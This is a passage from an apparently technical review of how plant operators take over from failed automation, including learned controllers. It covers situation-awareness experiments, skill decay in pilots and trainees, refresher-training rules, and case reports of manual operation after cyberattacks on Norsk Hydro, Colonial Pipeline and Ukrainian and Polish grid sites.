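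Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various process measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A common alternative is to pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask for current values, but the pauses interrupt realistic work. Current values are probably more important for a takeover, because an operator who takes over the column needs to know, for example, that the steam valve is already 93% open.

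The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed, but Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more. They could be an early sign of a real problem or just reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

Eight crews is also a very small sample. In a simple comparison of two conditions, it gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If the delay caused by automation varied from crew to crew with a standard deviation of one minute, the experiment could easily miss an average delay of less than about 70 seconds, which could matter on a process with only a few minutes to spare. The researchers later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time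 (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), so a large effect in this kind of work looks unlikely.

Because every scenario included a stuck relief valve, the crews may have expected one after the first run. This could have hidden a difference that appears only when a failure is a surprise. But crews still varied considerably in whether they discovered the block-valve remedy and how soon they used it.

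The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improves routine work but worsens recovery. It could test only the effect on recovery, and if Wickens and colleagues are right, it used the wrong kind of failure to do so.

#### What could explain the difference

Expertise is one possible explanation. A licensed operator knows how a plant behaves and may be able to work out its state from a few readings, which a student with a few hours' training cannot do. A realistic control room also has more clues and more distractions than a laboratory task.

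Teamwork may also have helped. In a crew of three, one person can follow the procedure while another watches the plant. Most of the laboratory studies tested people individually, so even an experienced operator working alone on a night shift at a small chemical plant might resemble the students in this respect.

The kind of automation probably matters too, because a crew can see which steps of a procedure are complete, whereas a column keeps changing while the operator is trying to understand it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a dynamic control task, which is more like running a column. The harmful effects of high automation have tended to be worse in continuous control.

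Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in a realistic plant, so how much each contributes is unknown. For a lone operator taking over a continuous process, it is safer to plan for a lumberjack effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that engineers should not estimate the size of the effect from student experiments, or assume that a well-staffed crew will experience it.

### When automatic pressure or temperature control fails

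Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested people on faults much closer to those in a process plant. They recruited 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. Each participant dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant:

- The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. The participant had to switch a nitrogen valve to manual and set a flow that maintained the pressure while a pump drew methanol out.
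- The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and adjust the pump's power in the meantime.
- Temperature control failed in the heat recovery section. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator would have repaired the cooling, and had to do so during a flood of alarms.

The four groups had increasing amounts of support. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had both plus an AI adviser. The adviser detected the fault early, described the fault's likely consequences and listed only the steps that applied.

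In the pressure and nitrogen faults, the group with the adviser switched to manual sooner and restored the pressure faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone (p < 0.001 for each). The adviser mainly saved time and did not significantly change the proportion of participants who failed. In the harder temperature fault, it did not clearly improve performance.

Prioritised alarms seemed to help in the temperature fault, where fewer participants let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). But Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests comparing these two groups. One or two results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so this one needs to be replicated. The evidence that the adviser affected speed is much stronger.

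Every fault began 60 seconds into the run, so participants had hardly any time to lose track of what the plant was doing. The experiment also did not compare people who had been controlling the plant with people who had been watching it. It shows how well people handle a failed control loop with different tools when they are fresh and expecting a fault, but it does not test Bainbridge's argument.

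Like APC, an AI adviser is a weak fallback if it shares a server with the learned controller, since the same outage or attack could affect both.

### Takeover from a learned controller

No published experiment appears to have studied plant operators taking over from a learned controller. The nearest work is in robotics, where researchers use human takeovers to collect training data. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), a person stands by while a learned policy controls a robot in a task such as scooping rice. When the robot is about to fail, the person takes control, makes a short correction and hands control back. The recorded corrections help train a better policy.

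This person watches one robot closely, expects it to fail and chooses when to step in. A plant operator may be looking after several hundred control loops when a controller that has worked for months suddenly stops.

*FailPoint-X* (2026) comes a little closer because the operator does not choose when to take over. The researchers took simulated runs in which a learned robot policy had failed, and picked ten random moments from a set interval in each. A single operator then tried to rescue the task from each one, making 2,823 attempts of up to 90 seconds. With only one operator, the results cannot show how much people differ. The operator also had not been monitoring the robot beforehand.

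The same method would work well on a plant simulator. Researchers could stop a learned controller at random moments during a developing fault and record how often operators recover the process. If most operators recovered the column from a deviation of 2 degrees but few from 4, the learned controller would have to hand over well before the deviation reached the calculated limit of 5 degrees.

A good experiment would compare operators who had spent the previous hour controlling the column themselves with operators who had spent it monitoring a learned or conventional controller. Each operator should face only one unexpected failure, because people who have seen one failure look out for the next. The participants should include experienced operators, some working alone and others in crews.

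Learned controllers could make takeover harder than the existing experiments indicate. They may run the plant at unfamiliar operating points and move valves in combinations that no operator would choose, as staff at ENEOS noticed. But a controller that keeps the process unusually steady could also give the operator an easier starting point. Only an experiment comparing learned controllers with conventional automation can show which effect is larger.

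### Displays and warnings that help

A good display can supply some of the knowledge that a monitoring operator lacks. For the column, it might answer these questions just after a learned controller has stopped:

| What the operator needs to know | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| What is controlling the steam valve? | Manual; no automatic control since 14:02 |
| What was the learned controller doing? | Opened the valve from 62% to 80% over two weeks; last move two minutes ago |
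| What was it trying to achieve? | Hold 150 °C with as little steam as possible |
| How much room is left? | 20 percentage points of valve opening |
| How long is left? | About 11 minutes to act before recovery becomes impossible |

#### Which mode is active

A busy crew can miss a change to manual, as happened with the fired heater, especially if the only sign is a small letter on the screen changing from A to M. The alarm should sound when automatic control stops and should list the valves that a person must now control.

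*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation examples to argue that interfaces must make the state and behaviour of automation clear. Even automation that is working as designed can lead to an accident if the crew doesn't fully understand what it is doing. The display for a learned controller should therefore show the active mode all the time, not just after a fault.

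Bainbridge warned that people find it hard to notice a gradual decline in a computer's performance, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". This is in some tension with NIST's advice that OT should degrade gracefully. A plant can follow both by moving down through its fallback modes in distinct steps and announcing each one. It should avoid letting a learned controller get worse while the display still shows it as healthy.

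#### What the controller was doing and why

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation. It cites a nuclear study in which operators supervised automation better when they could see which components were running and how those components worked and interacted. This finding is about supervision rather than takeover, though better supervision should make takeover easier.

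A record of recent actions is easy to provide. It would show the steam valve slowly opening, which would reveal the fouled heat exchanger even though the temperature had not changed. Bainbridge recommended that the automation watch for unusual movements like this, because people are unlikely to spot them.

The reasons for a learned controller's actions are harder to show. A PI loop opens the valve because the column is too cold, whereas a neural network may combine dozens of measurements in a way that can't be explained briefly. The display can still show the controller's objective, the limits that were restricting it and, if it uses a predictive model, what the model predicted would happen next. An invented explanation would be worse than none because an operator might act on it.

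Bainbridge suggested that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method is more efficient. For a learned controller, that could mean fewer and larger moves or a narrower operating range. This would sacrifice some of the energy saving, but operators would have a better chance of understanding the state of the system when they take over.

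#### How much time remains

A temperature deviation by itself does not tell most operators how urgent the problem is. In the earlier example, an uncorrected deviation d grew by 8% a minute and became unrecoverable at 5 degrees. The time remaining is

t = ln(5/d) / 0.08

The operator has about 11 minutes at a deviation of 2 degrees, but less than 3 minutes at 4 degrees. Doubling the deviation cuts the remaining time to a quarter, which is hard to judge from a temperature display.

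Vu and colleagues report that people take longer to resume control when they perceive no time pressure or are doing other tasks. A countdown could therefore speed up a takeover that is more urgent than it looks, but it could also rush an operator into a mistake when there is plenty of time. The estimate of the time remaining depends on sensors and a model of the process, so the display should show a cautious estimate and remove it if the measurements are in doubt.

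#### Physical controls

Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, propose switches and knobs that the automation can move, so that their position always matches the state of the system. In a chemical plant, for example, the cover over an emergency stop button could open by itself when conditions became unstable, but the operator would still decide whether to press the button. The idea is still a design concept with early prototypes, so there is no evidence yet that it makes takeovers faster or safer.

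During an attack, such a switch is only as trustworthy as the software that moves it. If the compromised controller can flip the switch to "manual" while still driving the valve, the operator is worse off than with no switch. The switch should physically disconnect the learned controller's signal, and a separate sensor should confirm the valve's actual position.

Bainbridge also warned that an operator who is highly practised with computer displays may be in serious difficulty if those displays are lost in an emergency. She supported a 1977 suggestion to put the main process information on directly wired displays and use software-driven displays only for the detail. On the column, that would mean wired gauges for temperature, pressure, level and steam valve position. Operators would have to use these gauges often enough to be comfortable with them.

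## Studies of skill loss after long periods of automation

An operator who has not run the column by hand for three years may no longer know how, even with good displays and gauges. Psychologists call this loss of a trained skill through lack of use "skill decay". They usually measure it by training people on a task, then testing them before and after a period without practice. Most of these periods last days or weeks, whereas a learned controller may run a process for years. The evidence about operators therefore comes partly from short experiments and partly from other occupations, especially airline pilots.

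### How quickly unused skills fade

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay. They measured each loss in standard deviations, which compare it with the ordinary spread of scores. If an average person loses one standard deviation, that person now scores about as well as someone at the 16th percentile of the group just after training. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives Arthur and colleagues' results by length of gap:

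| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The reported skill losses rise and fall as the gap in practice lengthens, probably because the studies used different tasks. Skill does not recover by itself in the second month. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, which matter most for a plant.

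Tatel's own analysis is much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, and covers only skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. The predicted loss of accuracy is about 0.5 standard deviations after three months and 1.2 after a year. According to the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after 13 months.

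Skills from real work held up better than laboratory tasks. People who had occasional chances to use a skill also lost accuracy more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only training relevant to workplaces. It found an average loss of just 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap, but none of its gaps was longer than 180 days.

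These averages are a poor guide to how much an experienced operator forgets. Most of the studies tested people who had only just learned the task, whereas an operator may have run a column by hand for twenty years before a learned controller was installed. Even in Tatel's collection, only 14 of 493 gaps were longer than a year. Running a column also depends more on deciding what to do than on moving a valve accurately, and Arthur and colleagues found that skill at mental tasks decayed faster than skill at physical ones.

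### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are the best-studied group of experts who work with automation every day. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two of them said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows pilots which control movements to make.)

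The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When they flew an arrival with neither aid, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48 cases and left their course once. They did not do significantly worse than with the autopilot on.

The 16 pilots had more trouble when they lost the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route, and had to navigate with older radio equipment. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

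Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings for them. With one exception, every pilot noticed that something was wrong each time. But when one altimeter gave a false reading, only 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the others, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Column operators checking a suspect thermometer against a local gauge could make the same mistake, noticing a strange reading and still acting on it.

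The pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they set it up and stop paying attention. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers can't establish it. Easily distracted people might navigate badly even if they had never used automation.

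The experiment also has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Some evidence of loss over time comes from a 1971 study, discussed by Casner and colleagues, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

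#### Recent practice and total experience

Finer measurements show that manual control skills fade somewhat. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline chose nearly all of them at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Late in a simulated flight, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to land by hand.

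The captains had over four times as many flying hours as the first officers, but had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licence. The captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had focused on decision-making, whereas the first officers' had included manual flying. Any of these differences could explain part of the result.

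Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, made up of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Because both fleets included captains and first officers, seniority can't explain the gap, though differences between the aircraft still might.

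For a plant, this means that operators with decades of experience may not be enough if they have not controlled the process recently. Managers also cannot rely on operators' own judgement of whether they could still do it. Haslbeck and colleagues cite an experiment by Gillen in which pilots rated their skills above their measured performance. Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) reports that the 30 airline pilots he tested flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

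### Refresher training in a simulated plant

The experiments closest to process control come from Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and their colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018), 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. They had to open valves and switch on heaters in the right order and at the right times, within three or four minutes. They trained for two hours in week 1. In week 2, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour and a fourth had none. In week 3, everyone started the plant again without help.

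Frank and Kluge ran the experiment three times, with 80 students each time. In one version, the 13 steps had a fixed order. In another, the last steps depended on a temperature. In the third, students had to carry out a second sequence whenever a tank became too full or too empty. The table shows how many litres of purified gas the average student produced at the end of training and in week 3.

| Refresher in week 2 | Fixed order | Steps that depend on temperature | Two sequences at once |
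|---|---|---|---|
| None | 337, then 83 | 396, then 19 | 490, then 44 |
| Four practice runs with the manual | 329, then 207 | 378, then 106 | 435, then 294 |
| One run as a test | 363, then 135 | 407, then 160 | 481, then 159 |

Practice seems to have preserved much of the skill, particularly in the version with two sequences. The remaining group rehearsed the procedure without running the plant, through exercises such as putting the steps in order. These exercises helped little when the steps depended on temperature, and average output in week 3 was less than one litre. In that version, the three refresher groups together did not produce significantly more than the group without a refresher (p = 0.074).

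The design exaggerates the absolute losses. Frank and Kluge took each student's best of four runs at the end of training but only the first run in week 3, and anyone's best run is likely to beat a single attempt. One mistake early in the start-up could also leave a student with no output. Comparisons between the groups are fairer because they all faced the same conditions. But the practice group ran the plant four times in week 2 and the test group only once, so the advantage of practice over testing may reflect the extra runs.

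Students are reasonable stand-ins for operators when testing whether running a procedure again helps people remember it, but poor ones for measuring how long an operator's skill lasts. Two hours of training leaves a much weaker memory than years of work, and Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising the group's research, lists experience, motivation and cognitive ability among the factors that help people retain a skill. Operators can also consult a written procedure, which the students could not do in week 3. But the students had only two weeks to forget, and their plant behaved exactly as it had in training.

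There is a little evidence from the industry itself. *What should I do now?* describes two field studies of short refreshers. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people had three team training sessions at work and used more of the teamwork skills afterwards. Trainees are closer to operators than engineering students are, but they have not spent years monitoring a controller.

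### Skill after an automated aid is removed

A more direct test would measure professionals' unaided performance before and after a period of working with an automated aid. The nearest example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that doctors performed without AI before and after several medical centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

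That is a fall of about a fifth, among working doctors and real patients. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and as Gan and Gan point out, the doctors may have made less effort or the patients may have been different. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The task also mainly involves noticing things in an image, which is closer to spotting a faulty reading than to steering a column back to its setpoint. Vu and colleagues question how far research on aircraft and nuclear plants applies to office work, and it is just as uncertain how far a clinical result applies to a control room.

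Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a case study in 2018 of an organisation that switched off an automated system altogether. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites it in arguing that organisations often expect their old abilities to return once a system is gone, but may find that they lack skilled staff, have lost unwritten knowledge, and no longer trust human judgement. A single case shows that this can happen but not how often. It also points to a problem that tests of individuals miss, because operators who retire take all of their skill with them. A plant could retrain its remaining operators only if someone still knew what to teach them.

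### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Managers might knowingly let skills fade. Gan and Gan show how this could happen in a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The model covers checking work, such as reviewing software changes, but not process control. Its numbers are illustrative and were not measured in any workplace.

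In the model, the chance of detecting an error is

detection = Φ( √(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645 )

K is the skill staff have gained from training and practice, and C is the checker's contribution, which is zero when the checker is unavailable. The 0.25 represents what an untrained person would notice. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

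Without a checker, raising K from 0 to 1 would increase detection from 12.6% to 29.9%, which might well be worth the cost. With the best checker in the model (C = 16), the same change would increase detection only from 99.1% to 99.4%. Skill is still valuable if the checker fails, but the organisation gets much less from it on an ordinary day, so it pays for less practice.

Gan and Gan calculated the cheapest long-run policy for three checkers:

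| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with the checker | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker detects almost every error until the checker fails, then misses nearly four in five. It begins retraining at once and has nearly caught up after ten periods. The organisation in the model expects skills to fade and bears the full loss from every missed error, so carelessness does not explain this result. Over a long history, its average mistake rate is 8.8%, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. That average assumes that errors are no more common during failures than at other times, so it would not apply if an attacker disabled the checker and introduced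 errors at the same moment.

The same mechanism would not apply directly to a learned controller, because it depends on human skill adding something while the checker is working. At ENEOS, the operators' ability to set the two valves adds almost nothing while the controller sets them. That ability would become less valuable if the controller failed less often, because the plant would need the operators less, but not just because the controller saved more steam. The operators also lose practice as a side effect of automation, whatever the managers decide.

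#### The delay before training helps

Another part of Gan and Gan's argument is simple arithmetic and carries over to plants more easily. Suppose operators need a skill level of 1 to run the process safely, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the controller fails. If they start at exactly 1, their skill in the four periods before the training takes effect is

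1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729

They are adequate only in the first period. To have a skill of 1 in the fourth, after three losses of 10%, they must start at

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the day the controller fails, operators therefore need 37% more skill than the job requires. If the training took eight periods to help, they would need 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.1, times the skill the job requires. Retraining operators after a failure cannot replace the skill they already have.

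The 10% loss is hypothetical. Manual control also differs from the example because operators who take over a column get practice from the first hour, so their skill may improve during the failure. If so, the first few hours would be the most dangerous, and the reserve would mainly have to cover those.

Gan and Gan also show that people can make up for some lost skill by being more cautious. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms 20% of the time, its detection rate at the start of a failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. Out-of-practice operators could similarly cut the column's feed at smaller deviations than usual, though this would reduce production somewhat.

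### Ways to keep operators in practice

#### Running the plant by hand

The most realistic practice is to switch the learned controller off on a schedule and let operators run the process. This would increase steam use at a column like the one at ENEOS, which used about 67% more steam under manual control. If one operator from each of five crews ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift every three months, it would be under manual control for 160 hours a year, or 1.8% of the time, and annual steam use would rise by about 1.2%. Each operator would make about 32 rounds of adjustments per shift. If three operators in every crew needed the practice, the extra steam use would triple.

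The evidence for scheduled practice is indirect. The pilot studies link recent practice with better hand control, and Tatel found slower decay among people who used a skill occasionally, but none of these studies compared operators with and without scheduled practice. Tatel's estimates predict less than half as much loss of accuracy after three months as after a year, so quarterly practice is a reasonable starting point, though an experienced crew might need less.

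Practice on the real plant can also cause the upsets it is meant to prepare people for. Managers will naturally schedule it for calm days, with the learned controller ready to resume, so operators will get little experience of handling rain, a changing feed or a false reading. The daily switching in the chiller trials tested the conventional rules thoroughly but gave nobody practice at manual control. A plant that relies on a person as its last resort therefore needs separate exercises in manual control.

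#### Simulators

Operators can use a simulator to practise handling faults that would be too dangerous to create on the plant. Building the simulator and updating it whenever the plant changes can be expensive. A plant with a learned controller may already have a simulator to build on, since ENEOS and Yokogawa trained their controller on one. That simulator would still need realistic screens and faults.

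Frank and Kluge's experiments and the virtual-reality study both support short simulator refreshers, at least for beginners. Gan and Gan also cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which medical simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. However, the pilots Haslbeck and colleagues tested all had four simulator sessions a year, and a quarter of the long-haul captains still strayed outside the licensing limits. Simulator time may help only with the skills practised in each session.

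The faults also need to vary. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings during regular training did no better than the others, possibly because the training repeated a few familiar failures. For the column, a session might combine a false thermometer with a sticking steam valve one quarter, and a lost network with a heavy feed the next. Operators should not know which fault to expect.

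Casner and colleagues also suggest training pilots to monitor automation more actively. A plant could ask operators to predict the controller's next action before it appears on the screen, which would cost almost nothing. But Casner and colleagues doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails, and they tested no method for helping them do so.

#### Minimum-practice rules

Voluntary practice is easy to postpone. In 2013, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that it was not well placed to determine how often they did, according to Gan and Gan. Some US rules set a fixed minimum instead:

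- A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.
- An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type during the previous 90 days.

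*What should I do now?* reports that the chemical industry has no refresher-training standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping. A rule like the one for reactor operators would be fairly expensive, because it requires at least 56 hours per person every quarter. In a plant where operators already work full-time, however, most would meet it without changing their schedules.

The seven-shift requirement has a weakness as a model for plants with learned controllers, because an operator could meet it by watching the controller without ever operating a valve. The annual test and the practice of abnormal events would do more to reveal or prevent a loss of manual skill.

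The US minimum of three landings in 90 days is probably too low for pilots to maintain precise manual control. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90 days, and a quarter of them still flew outside the licensing limits.

A better rule for the column would count only the hours in which an operator personally sets the valves, and would add an unannounced test on a simulator. Gan and Gan similarly recommend basing the amount of practice on the performance required, with regular unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. The tests have to be large enough to detect a loss of skill. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases could not reliably detect one period's loss. A plant that tests each operator on two or three faults a year would notice someone who could no longer run the column,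 but would probably miss a gradual decline unless it combined results from many operators over several years.

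## Case reports of plants run by hand after cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have forced power companies, factories and water works to run equipment by hand with little or no warning. Their experience covers things that simulator sessions usually leave out, such as whether enough people are available, the telephones work and anyone can find the old manuals. None of the accounts of these attacks mentions a learned controller, so any lesson about learned controllers is an inference from how plants manage without their ordinary computers.

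Companies use the phrase "manual operation" for at least three different situations. On the distillation column, they would look like this:

- The attack disables only business computers, such as those that handle orders and invoices. The column's PID loops and control-room screens still work, and the manual work is mostly planning and record-keeping on paper.
- The control room loses its screens or its connection to the column, but the equipment is sound. People go to the column, read the gauges and turn the valves.
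- The attack damages the controllers that run the loops. Someone has to work each valve continuously, reload the controllers' software or shut the column down.

A plant that runs well without its business computers may still have to stop if it loses its controllers. Readers therefore learn little from news that a company has "switched to manual" until the company says which systems it has lost.

### When business systems fail but the process can still run

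Early on 19 March 2019, Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium companies, found ransomware on its network. (Ransomware encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them.) Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that production lines stopped at some of the company's 170 plants while others switched to manual operation. Briggs wrote the article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

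The effect on each plant depended on what it made. On the first day, Hydro said its Norwegian smelters, which produce the raw metal, were running normally with more manual work. The plants that made rolled sheet and extruded parts had trouble connecting to their production systems, and several stopped. Two days later, sheet production was mostly back to normal, but Hydro reported that its extrusion business was running at about 50% of capacity. By 28 March, Hydro reported 80% to 85% in three of the extrusion units and 40% to 50% in the fourth, Building Systems.

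The comparison is useful because all the plants belonged to one company and faced the same attack. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its crew can keep working without new instructions. An extrusion plant makes parts for carmakers, builders and other customers, and its staff presumably needed the computers to know which parts to make next.

Manual operation of the smelters was also partly a precaution. Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) reports that Hydro ran them partly by hand to keep the attack from affecting them. Hydro may therefore have had more working automation at the smelters than it used.

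"Running as normal" still involved a lot of extra work. BTW Media, drawing on Microsoft's account, reports that staff worked with pen and paper and that former employees who knew the older processes came back to help. Hydro estimated that the first full week cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly in lost extrusion business. Operations were largely back to normal only at the end of June, according to Hydro's second-quarter results. Hydro later put the total cost at about 800 million kroner (roughly $90 million).

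Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to the New York area, shut down all 5,500 miles of its pipeline after ransomware struck its business network on 7 May 2021. The pipeline's controls still worked, but the company wanted to keep the attack from spreading. It ran one line between North Carolina and Maryland by hand while it had fuel in stock. The main lines did not restart until 12 May. Many filling stations in the south-eastern United States ran dry, partly because of panic buying, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

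Running a long pipeline by hand requires coordinated crews at many pumping stations and records of which fuel is where and who owns it, the kind of information business computers hold. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fines of nearly $1 million, alleging among other things that Colonial had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand. If the regulator was right, better preparation could have shortened the stoppage, even though the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls.

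### When the control room is blind

#### The Ukrainian distribution companies in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers by opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) counts more than 50 affected substations. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) counts at least 27 and adds that the real number was probably higher.

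During the hack of Ukraine's power grid, operators watched cursors move across their screens as the attackers opened the breakers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the attackers changed passwords so that the operators could not log back in. They also cut the backup power to a control centre at 6 p.m., and its staff could no longer see what was happening on the network.

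The attackers had overwritten the firmware of the converters that carry commands from the control room to the substations. E-ISAC explains that operators therefore could not close the breakers remotely, even if they recovered their workstations.

The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within six hours. The trade publication E&E News attributes the recovery to Soviet-era manual controls that were still in place. It also quotes Suzanne Spaulding, a US homeland security official, crediting the people who got into trucks and "knew where to go".

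Manual operation lasted far longer than the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory reports that more than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand. Sobczak and Behr add that the companies did not trust their networks enough to resume normal operation.

The companies would have needed 210 people on 40-hour weeks to keep one person at each of the 50 substations around the clock, since each site would have taken 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people. The accounts do not include the number of sites with permanent crews, and some may have needed a visit only when a breaker had to be opened or closed.

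Circumstances also made the emergency milder. Sobczak and Behr report that temperatures reached the 50s Fahrenheit (above 10 °C) that day in parts of the country, where December is usually bitterly cold. Six hours without power in a severe frost would have been much more dangerous. Hospitals and important government buildings also had their own generators, and many customers were used to power cuts.

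#### The Kyiv substation in 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer hit a transmission substation outside Kyiv. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the malware disrupted the power supply and deleted configuration files, so that operators could no longer monitor or control the substation. About 20% of Kyiv lost power, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness*.

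The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, described the response on Facebook the next day. Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) quotes him as saying that specialists promptly switched the equipment to manual mode, began restoring power 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and 15 minutes.

This was much faster than in 2015, but that is weak evidence that Ukrainian crews had improved, because they had one substation to deal with instead of dozens across three companies' territories. The statement doesn't include how many people took part, what it cost, or how long the substation stayed in manual mode after power returned.

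#### Polish wind and solar farms in 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms during snowy, cold weather. Their main targets were remote terminal units, which pass measurements and commands between each site and the company that runs the local grid. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, the attackers installed corrupted software on some units that made them restart endlessly. They logged in to others with a default password and ordered them to delete all their files.

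The grid companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska does not describe anyone running them by hand. The wind and solar generating equipment did not depend on the lost connection from minute to minute, much as a column's PID loops hold their last setpoints after the supervisory controller goes offline.

The farms' output stayed steady, but CERT Polska writes that the attackers had enough access to disrupt it. At two sites, the attackers also deleted files from devices that detect electrical faults and disconnect the affected equipment, and the devices shut down. CERT Polska's calculations indicate that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

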